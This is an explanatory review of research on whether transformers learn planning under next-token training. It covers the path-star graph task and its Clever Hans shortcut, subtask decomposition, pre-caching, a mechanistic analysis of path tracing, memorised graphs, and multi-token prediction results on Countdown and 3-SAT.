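In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund proposes a general explanation. He counts everything that training supplies as supervision: the target tokens, the true earlier tokens of the answer and the edge list. In the Clever Hans cheat, the earlier tokens and the edge list together reveal the answer. He calls this supervision adulteration, meaning that surplus information in the input turns most targets into edge look-ups.

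This is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's own account, but it leads to a different remedy. Their teacherless training removed the cheat, whereas Frydenlund argues that the model can keep using it as long as training also provides subtask decomposition, meaning smaller versions of the problem from which the model can learn the steps one at a time. The original task provides no smaller problems that the cheat doesn't already solve. Its arms all have the same length and the goal is always at the end of one, so choosing the first node always requires tracing the whole arm.

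### A goal part-way along the arm

The simplest way to provide smaller versions is to change the question. Frydenlund sometimes named a node part-way along the arm as the goal, while the model still had to write the whole arm. In the example, the answer is always 4, 8, 2, 7, but the work needed to find 8 varies:

| Goal in the question | How the model can find the first node, 8 | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
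| 8 | Copy the goal, which is a neighbour of the start | 0 |
| 2 | Find the edge that ends in 2 | 1 |
| 7 | Find the edge that ends in 7, then the edge that ends in 2 | 2 |

A model that has learned to answer when the goal is 2 can apply the same lookup twice when the goal is 7. This lets it learn the steps one at a time instead of searching for the whole sequence at once. The objective and the true earlier nodes stay the same, and the cheat still predicts everything after 8.

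At test time the goal was always the last node. With arms of four nodes, 16 of 20 runs succeeded across graphs with two to five arms. The result depended heavily on the rest of the setup. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, 100 possible labels and a question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. He reports that Hu and colleagues, who proposed a new architecture for the task, had tried part-way goals and found they did not help. He suggests that researchers using this setup could easily see only failures, especially if they run few seeds. Tuning is also hard when every setting scores at chance, so he chose his settings on the version with interleaved arms.

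### Other ways to supply smaller problems

Frydenlund tested several other changes on small decoder-only models, with 100 million freshly generated examples per run.

Mixing path lengths has much the same effect as moving the goal. Some training graphs have arms of only one or two nodes, so the model can learn a short trace before it needs a long one. Varying only the number of arms did not help, presumably because extra arms do not add steps to the trace.

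Split trees change the shape of the graph. Suppose node 8 leads to both 2 and a new node, 11, and the goal, 7, lies beyond 2. The model must visit every node of the tree and finish at the goal, so the correct answer is 4, 8, 11, 2, 7. To choose 11 rather than 2 after 8, the model must determine that 7 lies beyond 2. Each split is therefore a small path-star problem with two arms. Nine-tenths of the training graphs were trees, but the test graphs were ordinary path-stars. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports a related benefit from binary trees.

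Masking hides some earlier nodes of the answer, and replacement swaps them for random ones. As in teacherless training, a model that can't see 8 can still find 2 by tracing one step back from 7. That step is the first half of the trace it needs to find 8.

The remaining changes add a second loss over several future tokens. With the bag-of-words loss, the model predicts all the nodes still to come, in no particular order. Before it writes 8, it has to predict 8, 2 and 7, so predicting 2 correctly lowers the loss even if the model can't yet predict 8.

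Frydenlund's own proposal, ranking-into-the-future, also uses the order of the nodes. Let $s_i(x)$ be the score the model gives to node $x$ when it is about to write the $i$-th token of the path $r_1, \dots, r_L$. The added loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=i}^{L}\sum_{k=j+1}^{L}\max\bigl(0,\;1-(s_i(r_j)-s_i(r_k))\bigr).$$

Each term compares two nodes still to come and is zero once the earlier one scores at least 1 higher than the later one. If 8 scores 2.0 and 2 scores 1.5 when 8 is the next node, that pair adds 0.5 to the loss. A second part of the loss, which Frydenlund found crucial, ranks every node on the path above every node off it. A model that fails the task gives 9, 8 and 5 equal scores, and the second part pushes 8 above the other two.

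The table gives the percentage of runs, usually five per graph, that succeeded on graphs with 2, 3, 4 and 5 arms, in that order. Arm lengths exclude the start, and a dash means no result was reported.

| Change | Plain next-token prediction? | Arms of 4 nodes | Arms of 6 nodes | Arms of 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | – |
| Interleaved arms, each in order | Yes | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / – / – |
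| Part-way goals | Yes | 100 / 100 / 80 / 40 | 100 / 80 / 20 / 40 | – |
| Mixed path lengths | Yes | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 / 0 |
| Split trees | Yes | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 / 20 / 60 | 80 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Masking and replacement | Same loss, altered input | 80 / 80 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 80 / – / – |
| Bag-of-words loss | No | 100 / 100 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 20 / 0 |
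| Ranking-into-the-future | No | 100 / 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 80 / 60 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 |

Frydenlund counts masking as standard next-token training because developers have long used such noise with the usual loss. But masking hides some of the true earlier tokens, and Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the failure on the model always receiving them. Masking's success therefore fits their account at least as well as his. Part-way goals and mixed path lengths are better evidence for his account because they don't change the loss and the model can still use the cheat.

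No method kept working as the number and length of arms increased. Ranking-into-the-future scaled best, learning graphs with two or three arms of 11 nodes in every run. With arms of 14 nodes, it succeeded in three of five runs on graphs with two arms and in none on graphs with three. Many unsuccessful runs had risen above chance by the end, so some might have succeeded with longer training. Frydenlund calls scaling the main limitation of his work but argues that small graphs are enough to refute a claim that the task is unlearnable.

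Frydenlund also concludes that subtask decomposition is necessary to learn the task. This claim is stronger than his own data support, because models learned the interleaved version, which contains no smaller problems. Some of Xu and colleagues' large models also learned short arms from the first node alone. Smaller problems make the fully shuffled task much easier to learn, but Frydenlund doesn't explain why they would be necessary.

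### Is rebuilding the arm different from planning?

Frydenlund also argues that planning isn't what makes the task hard. His evidence comes from scratchpads, the intermediate notes a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad containing the arm in reverse makes the task trivial, so he tried one that reveals less. The model had to list the first and last node of each arm, sorted by label. In the example it would write 5 6, 8 7, 9 3, and could then find the first node in the pair that contains 7.

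Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded, all on graphs with two arms. The models learned to identify the first nodes, which are neighbours of the start, and the last nodes, which appear in only one edge. They also learned to sort whichever of these sets the lists put in order. But they could not match each first node with the last node on the same arm. On graphs with four arms, they chose the first partner correctly about a quarter of the time, the next about a third, and the next about half, as they would by guessing among the remaining nodes.

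After writing 8, the model only had to follow the edges to 2 and then 7. It had no choices to make and no goal to consider, but it still failed. Frydenlund concludes that rebuilding the arm is the hard part, not planning.

In the original task, however, reconstructing the arm is the lookahead. To write 8, the model has to trace back from 7 to 2, and 2 comes after 8 in the answer.

The scratchpad result shows that the difficulty isn't specific to planning. These models struggle to chain several lookups internally when training supervises only the end result, even on tasks with no goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument implies the same difficulty, so the result supports their explanation of why the first node is hard to learn. The result counts against them only if they present the failure as specific to planning.

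Frydenlund's conclusion is more convincing if planning means comparing alternatives before choosing one. A model tracing backward from 7 never has to compare alternatives, because only one edge leads into each node. A model can solve the path-star task without planning in that sense, so failing the task is poor evidence that a model can't learn to compare alternatives.

### Search on more varied graphs

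If smaller problems help, a model trained on graphs of varying difficulty should learn to search. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues had already tested something close to this in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). They gave small transformers a start node, a goal node and a directed graph without loops, and trained them to predict only the next node on a path to the goal. There were no later answer tokens to predict, so the Clever Hans cheat could not arise.

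The researchers compared three kinds of training graph. Randomly generated graphs rarely required looking more than one or two steps ahead. Star graphs varied in the number and length of their arms. The third kind, "balanced" graphs, had equal shares of problems for each number of steps, up to 20. The researchers built these so that simple heuristics would not solve them. The main model had six layers and no causal mask, and was trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes each.

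The model trained on random graphs did poorly even on problems five steps deep. The model trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on random ones. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three types of graph. When the researchers limited its training to problems at most 12 steps deep, it could still solve problems 13 and 14 steps deep, but not deeper ones.

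Saparov and colleagues studied how the model searched by altering its attention and input and measuring which changes affected the prediction. They found that it searched from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer records that node 1 reaches 3 and that 3 reaches 5, the next can record that 1 reaches 5. The distance covered can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. So a transformer trained on one target token per example can learn genuine multi-step lookahead within a single prediction, if the training problems range from easy to hard.

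Frydenlund gives the same explanation for Saparov and colleagues' success with star graphs, whose arms varied in length, unlike those in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs. But Saparov and colleagues also removed the causal mask for these graphs and trained on far more examples, so the varied lengths may not account for the whole difference. Frydenlund's own experiments with mixed arm lengths are a better test because they kept the causal mask, and the models still succeeded on short arms.

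The method of Saparov and colleagues did not scale either. As graphs grew, models had more trouble learning even the training problems, and adding parameters did not help. Frydenlund reads their results as showing that fewer than 20% of runs succeeded on balanced graphs with more than 40 nodes. Saparov and colleagues also let models write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up to try another. This made the task easier to learn, but models still struggled on larger graphs. The researchers concluded that standard training would not teach transformers to search robustly.

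A shortage of examples can't explain the difficulty with large graphs, because the researchers generated new examples throughout training. The cheat can't explain it either, at least in the version with a single target. So part of the difficulty must come from something other than teacher forcing, and removing the cheat may not be enough to overcome it.

### How much of the original claim survives

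Bachmann and Nagarajan never claimed that teacher forcing always makes the first node unlearnable, and they listed exceptions. Their wording varied, however. Frydenlund quotes them as calling the solution "harder or potentially intractable" to learn from the remaining tokens, but also as saying that the first node "may become impossible to learn".

His experiments refute the stronger wording as a general statement, but not the claim that ordinary training is much less effective than it would be without the cheat. On the fully shuffled task, his decoder-only models succeeded with plain next-token prediction only when he changed the training problems. With teacherless training, GPT-2 Large succeeded on several graphs without such a change.

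The two sets of experiments are compatible. Changing either the objective or the data can fix the failure, even when the other stays the same. The failure therefore comes from the combination of the two rather than from either alone. Frydenlund's results still weaken the inference from this puzzle to next-token training in general, because other training data might supply the intermediate steps that the path-star task leaves out.

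Nagarajan's later work comes closer to this view. His 2025 paper with Noroozizadeh and colleagues on memorised graphs describes the path-star task as "adversarially designed" to make next-token training fail. It also limits the search argument to training that doesn't supervise each step. But it still treats the failure on graphs given in the prompt as established.

Frydenlund argues that researchers should stop using the path-star task to evaluate new planning methods, though he considers it useful for studying shortcuts. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* still used it in November 2025 as a minimal test of the lookahead needed for storytelling. If Frydenlund is right about why the task is hard, a method could score well on it just by supplying the missing intermediate steps, without being any better at planning a story.

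## The case that next-token training rewards preparation for later words

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the path-star failure to later tokens no longer providing any training signal about the first node. Their explanation assumes that training on a later token can affect what a model computes at an earlier position. This is true of transformers, so next-token training can reward work done in advance.

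### How a later loss reaches an earlier position

A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at every position of a text in every layer. It predicts the next token from the hidden state at the current position, but attention also lets it use the hidden states of earlier positions. When a model predicts "rabbit" at the end of the couplet, it can use the hidden state at the line break. If that state already represents words that rhyme with "grab it", the prediction is easier and the loss is lower.

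Training traces the loss back through every computation that contributed to the prediction. For each parameter, it finds a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter changes, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The computation at the line break contributed to the prediction of "rabbit", so the loss on "rabbit" changes that computation too, even if a list of rhymes didn't help predict the word right after the line break.

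Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a sum. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the parameters $\theta$ that the model uses at position $i$. (All the copies are equal, because a transformer uses the same parameters everywhere.) For a text of $n$ positions,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j .$$

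The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at position $i$, while the terms with $j > i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve the prediction at a later position $j$. A text with 64 positions has 64 terms with $j = i$ and 2,016 with $j > i$.

These later terms can change the model's computation but not the text. Under teacher forcing, the line opens with the poet's word regardless of what the model predicted. If a model shifted probability toward an opening word that makes the rhyme easier to reach, it would lose accuracy at that position and gain nothing later, because the rest of the line stays the same. So next-token training rewards a model for anticipating where the poet's line is going, but never for favoring words that would make the rhyme easier. The model may still learn to choose words that set up a rhyme in its own writing, if it learns to predict poets who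 do this.

Training also rewards preparation for a later token only if there is still some loss on that token to reduce. In the path-star task, the Clever Hans cheat reduces the loss on later nodes to nearly zero, so that loss provides almost no training signal for predicting the first node.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often read later tokens from a model's current hidden state. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the current one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps the current prediction, and the same information happens to be useful later.

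To tell these apart, they trained models with the $j > i$ terms removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read the hidden states of earlier positions, but the gradient from a later loss doesn't flow back into those states. The later loss can therefore improve how the model reads an earlier state, but not how the model produced it. They call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. They also prove that myopic training converges to a model that doesn't sacrifice current predictions for later ones, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which real networks do not have.

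Their first experiment used artificial data that reward pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and the result $z_n$ of a biased coin toss, which is 1 with probability $p$. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n .$$

When the coin shows 0, the model copies the current number. When it shows 1, the model has to add up the values of $\sin(10x)$ for the previous ten numbers. It is easier to compute and store $\sin(10x_n)$ when $x_n$ arrives, even though the value never helps at position $n$, than to compute all ten sines at once.

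Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on this task with both methods. The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training method | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models learned the task, and the myopic models did little better than outputting zero. Probes of the ordinary models could read $\sin(10x_n)$ from the hidden state after the first layer, where it had no immediate use. The result for $p = 0.01$ is the most surprising, because the model learned to prepare values that it would usually never use. The chance that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

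Multiplication gives a less artificial example. A model with ordinary training multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 26% for a myopic model. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict, so the model can use those positions for other computation. Longer padding improved the ordinary model's accuracy, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

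*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a similar result on a task that needs two steps. The first half of each text is random tokens. The second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. To do well, a model must record in its first layer which tokens come right after an "A", and then collect those tokens in its second layer. This record doesn't help the model predict the first half, because those tokens are random. Myopic models could not learn the task at all.

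The same paper distinguishes pre-caching from a third source of such features, called circuit sharing. Since a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a computation it learns because it is useful at one position will also run at positions where it isn't. When the researchers gave each position its own parameters and also blocked the gradients from later losses, the models represented the currently useless features least reliably. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing made these representations more reliable. So a model can contain information about the future even when training on later losses didn't produce it.

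### How much ordinary text calls for

These tasks show that next-token training can teach a model to prepare for later words when the data require it. To test whether ordinary text requires it, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The baseline in the last row could use only the current token.

| Model | Average loss per token |
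|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets about 94% of that benefit. It did slightly better than the ordinary model near the beginning of a text, where there is little earlier text to use, but did worse after that. Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparation worsens the ordinary model's current predictions. They trained a second model only on current predictions, giving it the ordinary model's hidden states for earlier positions, and its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They conclude that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

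Wu and colleagues continued training Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with and without the gradients from later losses. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training. Switching methods may have disrupted them, which would widen the gap, or they may have kept some of what they had learned, which would narrow it. Throughout the original training of the 410-million-parameter model, the gradient from each position's own loss was larger than the gradient from later losses, so preparation was at most a secondary influence on that model.

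Wu and colleagues describe the larger models as "planning for the future", but the myopia gap is a poor measure of planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. In the earlier sentence about someone who handles financial records, a model that represents "accountant" early can use it to choose "an", and again at the next position to write "accountant". Training on the loss for "an" alone is enough to produce this. The early representation is therefore a breadcrumb, but it is also the kind of foresight that Hanna and Ameisen count as planning, so a model with a small gap may still plan. A stored sine is pre-caching, but it doesn't influence anything the model writes in between, so a large gap doesn't show that a model plans.

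Average loss can also hide the benefit of early preparation. If only one token in a hundred depends on it, a large improvement on that token would barely change the average. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little room for preparation over longer distances.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the horizon depends on the training data. Before they began to write, models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained on a path-finding task carried a comparatively large amount of information about tokens much further ahead, under both next-token and multi-token training. This finding is also only a correlation.

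### A small transformer that traces back from the goal

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) provides causal evidence by analyzing the internal workings of a path-finding model. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small decoder-only transformer, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters, on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes in which each node leads to at most two others. As in the path-star task, the prompt contains a shuffled list of edges, then a goal at the end of a branch and the start node, and the model has to write the path from start to goal. After training, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

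Suppose the start is node 3, the goal is 14, and the tree has the edges 3-6, 3-12, 6-1, 6-9, 9-5 and 9-14. The answer is 3, 6, 9, 14. To choose 6 over 12, the model has to find out which of them leads to 14, and Brinkmann and colleagues found that it does so by backward tracing:

1. In the first layer, the model copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second. The position of 14 in the edge 9-14 now also holds 9.
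2. The model copies the goal, 14, to the position where it has to choose the next node.
3. In the second layer, an attention head looks for the edge that ends in 14 and copies its other node, 9.
4. In the third layer, another head looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies 6. Since 6 is a neighbour of the start, the model writes it.

They call the heads in steps 3 and 4 deduction heads. A deduction head copies the token before an earlier match, whereas an induction head copies the token after it. The model has five layers after the first, so it can climb as many as five edges before it writes any tokens.

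The researchers tested this account by swapping a head's output between trees. If the head in the third layer writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees in which node 6 is in that position. These swaps left performance almost unchanged for paths of up to five edges, which is strong evidence that the heads do what the account claims.

The explanation is less complete for longer paths. The model also traces backward from other nodes, stores the resulting pieces of path at other positions in the prompt, and joins them when it has to choose. If that isn't enough, it identifies which neighbours of the current node are dead ends and uses this to guess. On these paths, the heads in the last two layers no longer behave as simple deduction heads.

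The first step is a clear case of the loss on later tokens shaping what the model computes at an earlier position. The model was trained to predict only the path, so no loss at an edge's position rewards combining the edge's two nodes. The model could have learned to combine them only because doing so lowers the loss on the path.

The reason this training succeeded at all is less obvious, because much of it resembles training that fails on path-stars. The model has a causal mask, it receives the true earlier nodes, the edges are shuffled individually, and the question comes after the graph. The training set is even smaller than Bachmann and Nagarajan's. But the graph has a different shape. In a path-star, each node after the start has only one successor, which makes the cheat possible. In the tree, node 6 leads to both 1 and 9, and the model has to find the node just before 14 to choose between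 them. That takes one step back from the goal, while choosing 6 takes two. Predicting the next node at each later branching point therefore trains the model on a shorter version of the first decision. This is the subtask decomposition that Frydenlund considers essential.

The experiments with branching trees in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* support the same conclusion. However, the comparison with path-stars is not controlled, because Brinkmann and colleagues also used one token for a node at the start of an edge and another for the same node at the end of an edge, which may have made the lookups easier to learn.

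### A path-star graph stored in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a model can learn to find paths in a path-star graph if it memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. Some training examples required the model to name a neighbour of a given node, so that it learned every edge. Others required it to produce the whole path from the start to the last node of a given arm. These path examples covered three-quarters of the arms, and the researchers tested the model on the rest. The largest graphs had 10,000 arms, so a random guess at the first node on the arm would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

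Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether pre-caching explains the difference and found that gradients from later nodes were not essential. Recalling an edge from memory might be harder than finding it in the prompt, so the Clever Hans cheat would take longer to learn, and gradients from later nodes would have time to help the model learn the first one. In that case, the model should learn the path from the goal backward, as GPT-2 Large did under teacherless training, but it learned the nodes in no particular order. It also still succeeded when the first node was the only part of the path it had to predict.

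The explanation they propose lies in how the model stores the edges. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of node $u$, the list of numbers that represents it, and let $f(u)[v]$ be the score the model gives to $v$ as the node that goes with $u$. They contrast two kinds of memory:

$$\text{associative: } f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{\top} W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v)$$

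In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix $W$ is a table of edges. The table records that 7 is connected to 2 and that 2 is connected to 8, but it has no entry linking 7 to 8, so the model has to chain lookups to get from one to the other. In geometric memory, connected nodes have similar embeddings, so if 7 is close to 2 and 2 is close to 8, then 7 also tends to be close to 8. All the nodes of an arm form a cluster, and the model can find the first node by choosing the neighbour of the start whose embedding is most similar to the goal's.

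The model can't use this arrangement when the graph is in the prompt, because the labels are reassigned in every example. Nodes 7 and 8 may share an arm in one graph and lie on different arms in the next, so no fixed embedding can record which nodes belong together. The model has to work out the grouping for each graph, which requires the chain of lookups that is so hard to learn from the first node alone.

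The clusters also appeared in models trained only on edges, never on paths. After further training on the first node alone, these models were highly accurate on new arms. So plain next-token training on pairs of neighbours had prepared them well for a task that involves looking many steps ahead.

But it is hard to say that the training objective rewarded this preparation, because a table of edges fits the training data just as well. Training can also find a table faster. On very small graphs with wide models, an associative memory formed within two training steps, while a geometric one took about 100. Limited capacity doesn't explain the clusters either, since they formed even in models with ample room for a table. In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the effect to training's tendency to favour a graph's broad structure over its details, but they don't explain why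 deeper models behave the same way.

The result also depended on how the researchers presented the graph. On the large graphs, the model had to see each edge in both directions, because models that learn a link in one direction often cannot follow it in reverse. The researchers also added blank tokens before the answer to give the model more computation. They are unsure whether anything similar happens with natural language, where relations take many forms.

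### Relations that never appear together

*ALPINE* (2024), an earlier analysis of memorised graphs by Wang, Shen and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It also uses one fixed graph, in which each edge points one way and the edges never form a loop. Each training example names a source and a target, then lists a path between them. At test time the model receives a new source and target and has to write the path.

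The paper analyses a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head, which always attends to the target. When the current node is $i$ and the target is $t$, this model gives each possible next node $k$ the score

$$\text{score}(k) = W^{M}_{(i,k)} + W^{V}_{(t,k)} .$$

The first matrix comes to record which nodes directly follow $i$ (adjacency), and the second comes to record which nodes lead to $t$ (reachability). A good next node scores highly on both, so the rule is a sensible way to find a path. The model learns this rule through next-token training, without any instruction to plan. The reachability entries also let the target influence the first step.

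The model learns reachability only from pairs it has observed, though. An entry $W^{V}_{(t,k)}$ rises only if $k$ appears as a next node in some training path to $t$. Suppose the training data contain these three paths:

- from 1 to 3: 1, 2, 3
- from 3 to 5: 3, 4, 5
- from 1 to 6: 1, 6

The model now has to find a path from 1 to 5. The correct path is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and every edge on it appears in the training data. At node 1, the adjacency matrix allows both 2 and 6. The reachability entries for target 5 favour 4 and 5, which appeared on the way to it, but not 2, because no training path to 5 went through 2. Neither matrix therefore favours 2 over 6. The training data includes paths from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 5, but the model doesn't combine them.

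Real models show a milder version of this weakness. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) summarise the earlier results in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*. Models trained on next tokens were right more than 90% of the time if the source, or a node directly after it, had appeared on a training path to the target. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the nearest such node was two steps from the source. Zhong and colleagues extend the analysis to multi-token training, which can supply some of the missing relations.

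In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' study of memorised graphs, the models connected the first and last nodes of arms held back for testing, even though those nodes had never appeared in the same training example. This rules out the broad reading of *ALPINE*, that next-token training can only teach a model relations between things that appeared together in training. *ALPINE*'s mathematical result still stands, because it concerns a one-layer model with a fixed attention pattern.

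Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the results differed because their models were trained on individual edges, while the models in the earlier study were trained only on complete paths. Their training data also included every edge in both directions, and a path-star, whose arms never meet, is easier to sort into clusters than a graph whose paths cross. Adding separate edge examples to the earlier study's data would test their suspicion.

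## The case for training on several future tokens at once

Teacherless training, which hides the true earlier nodes, taught GPT-2 Large to solve several path-star graphs, but the other two models mostly failed without those nodes. Multi-token prediction changes training less because the model still receives the true text so far. At each position, it has to predict the next several tokens instead of one. In the path-star task, this adds predictions that the model cannot make using the Clever Hans cheat.

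### The multi-token loss

In the design that Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, the model has $k$ output heads. An output head is the final part of the network, which turns a hidden state into probabilities for one token. The first head predicts the next token, the second head the token after that, and so on. If $\mathrm{LM}^{(m)}_\theta$ is the probability given by head $m$, the loss is

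$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log \mathrm{LM}^{(m)}_\theta(r_{i+m-1};\,p,\,r_{<i})\right].$$

The loss omits terms for tokens past the end of the answer. With $k = 1$, it is the next-token loss. Every term depends on the true earlier tokens $r_{<i}$, so training still uses teacher forcing.

For the graph with start 4, goal 7 and correct path 4, 8, 2, 7, the table gives a simple rule that would predict each token when $k$ is 2.

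| True answer so far | First head's target | Rule | Second head's target | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 4 | Copy the start | 8 | Trace back two edges from 7 |
| 4 | 8 | Trace back two edges from 7 | 2 | Trace back one edge from 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Find the edge that leaves 8 | 7 | Copy the goal |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Find the edge that leaves 2 | – | – |

In ordinary training, the model predicts 2 after receiving 8, so it can look up the edge 8-2. The second head has to predict 2 one position earlier, when the model has received only 4. Following edges outward from 4 leads to 1, 2 or 10, which leaves a one-in-three guess. To do better, the model has to find the edge that ends in 7, which is the first half of the trace that leads to 8. The second head therefore gives the model a smaller version of the main problem, which Frydenlund thinks ordinary training lacks, without changing the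 graphs.

The first head can still use the cheat to predict 2 and 7. On a longer arm, the second head can use a longer version of it, following two edges forward from a node that training has already revealed.

Teacherless training removes the cheat completely, but the model must then generate its answers from dummy tokens too. After multi-token training, the extra heads can be dropped, and the model generates as usual, one token at a time from its own output. Multi-token training also keeps the easy predictions, which may be what the weaker models lacked in teacherless training.

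### Results on graphs and puzzles

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* compares the two objectives most directly. On graphs with two arms of four nodes after the start, next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, however many examples the researchers used. Training a model with 16 million parameters to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples.

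One extra token is enough, possibly because it gives the model an easier target to learn first. The first node on these arms is three steps back from the goal, but right after the start, the second head has to predict a node only two steps back. Xu and colleagues found that a small transformer could learn to trace two steps, but not three, from supervision on the first node alone. The model may therefore be able to learn the second head's task, and it then needs only one more step to reach the first node. If this is the reason, longer arms should require more extra tokens.

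Another experiment used a model with 25 million parameters, trained on a million graphs with five arms of equal length. After next-token training, the model got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of new ones, which is again chance level. When trained to predict three tokens at each position, it got all the training examples and all the new ones right. While choosing the first node, the multi-token model attended strongly to the goal in its third and fourth layers, whereas the next-token model attended mainly to the start. These attention patterns fit backward tracing, but they are only correlational evidence.

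The researchers tested whether blocking the cheat explains the whole benefit by using binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and the cheat is unavailable. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with few examples or small models. So the extra predictions seem to help even where there is no cheat to block. The researchers warn that a large model with 500,000 examples might memorise every possible tree problem, so the comparisons with less data are more informative.

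They then tried two puzzles that resemble planning more closely. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. With 90, 8, 20 and 50 and a target of 24, one solution is 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30, 720 ÷ 30 = 24. The first equation is useful only because 720 can later be divided by 30 to give 24. In 3-SAT, the model has to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. If the conditions include "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_2$", then $x_2$ must be false, so $x_1$ must be true. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

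| Tokens predicted at each position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large. The 3-SAT problems had seven variables, so seven predictions are enough to cover a truth value for each. The gain on Countdown is under five points, and adding a second extra token made more difference than adding most of the later ones.

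Countdown results also depend heavily on the setup. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, next-token training solved 33.1% of problems, and training the model to predict eight additional tokens raised this to 57.3%. That paper used half as many training problems and put eight blank tokens before the answer to give the model more computation.

### Why an extra head can help

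*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* also includes a proof for a very small case. The graph has two arms with two nodes each after the start, and the model is a simplified transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. Suppose the start is 4, the goal is 7, and the arms are 4-8-7 and 4-9-3. The model receives the four edges in some order, then the goal, then the start, for example 9-3, 4-8, 8-7, 4-9, 7, 4. It has to write 8 next. The solution in the proof has two steps:

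1. In the first layer, every position copies the token just before it. The last position now holds the goal, 7, and the position of 7 in the edge 8-7 now holds 8.
2. In the second layer, the last position uses the 7 it has copied to find 7 in the edge list, and reads off the 8 stored there.

The two steps are hard to learn because neither is useful without the other. Under next-token training, the first layer can learn only through the second, which at the start of training averages over all positions. With two-token training, the extra head reads directly from the first layer and has to predict 7, the token after next. Since 7 always comes just before the last position, this loss trains the first layer to copy the previous token, whatever state the second layer is in. The second layer then has to learn a simple matching problem.

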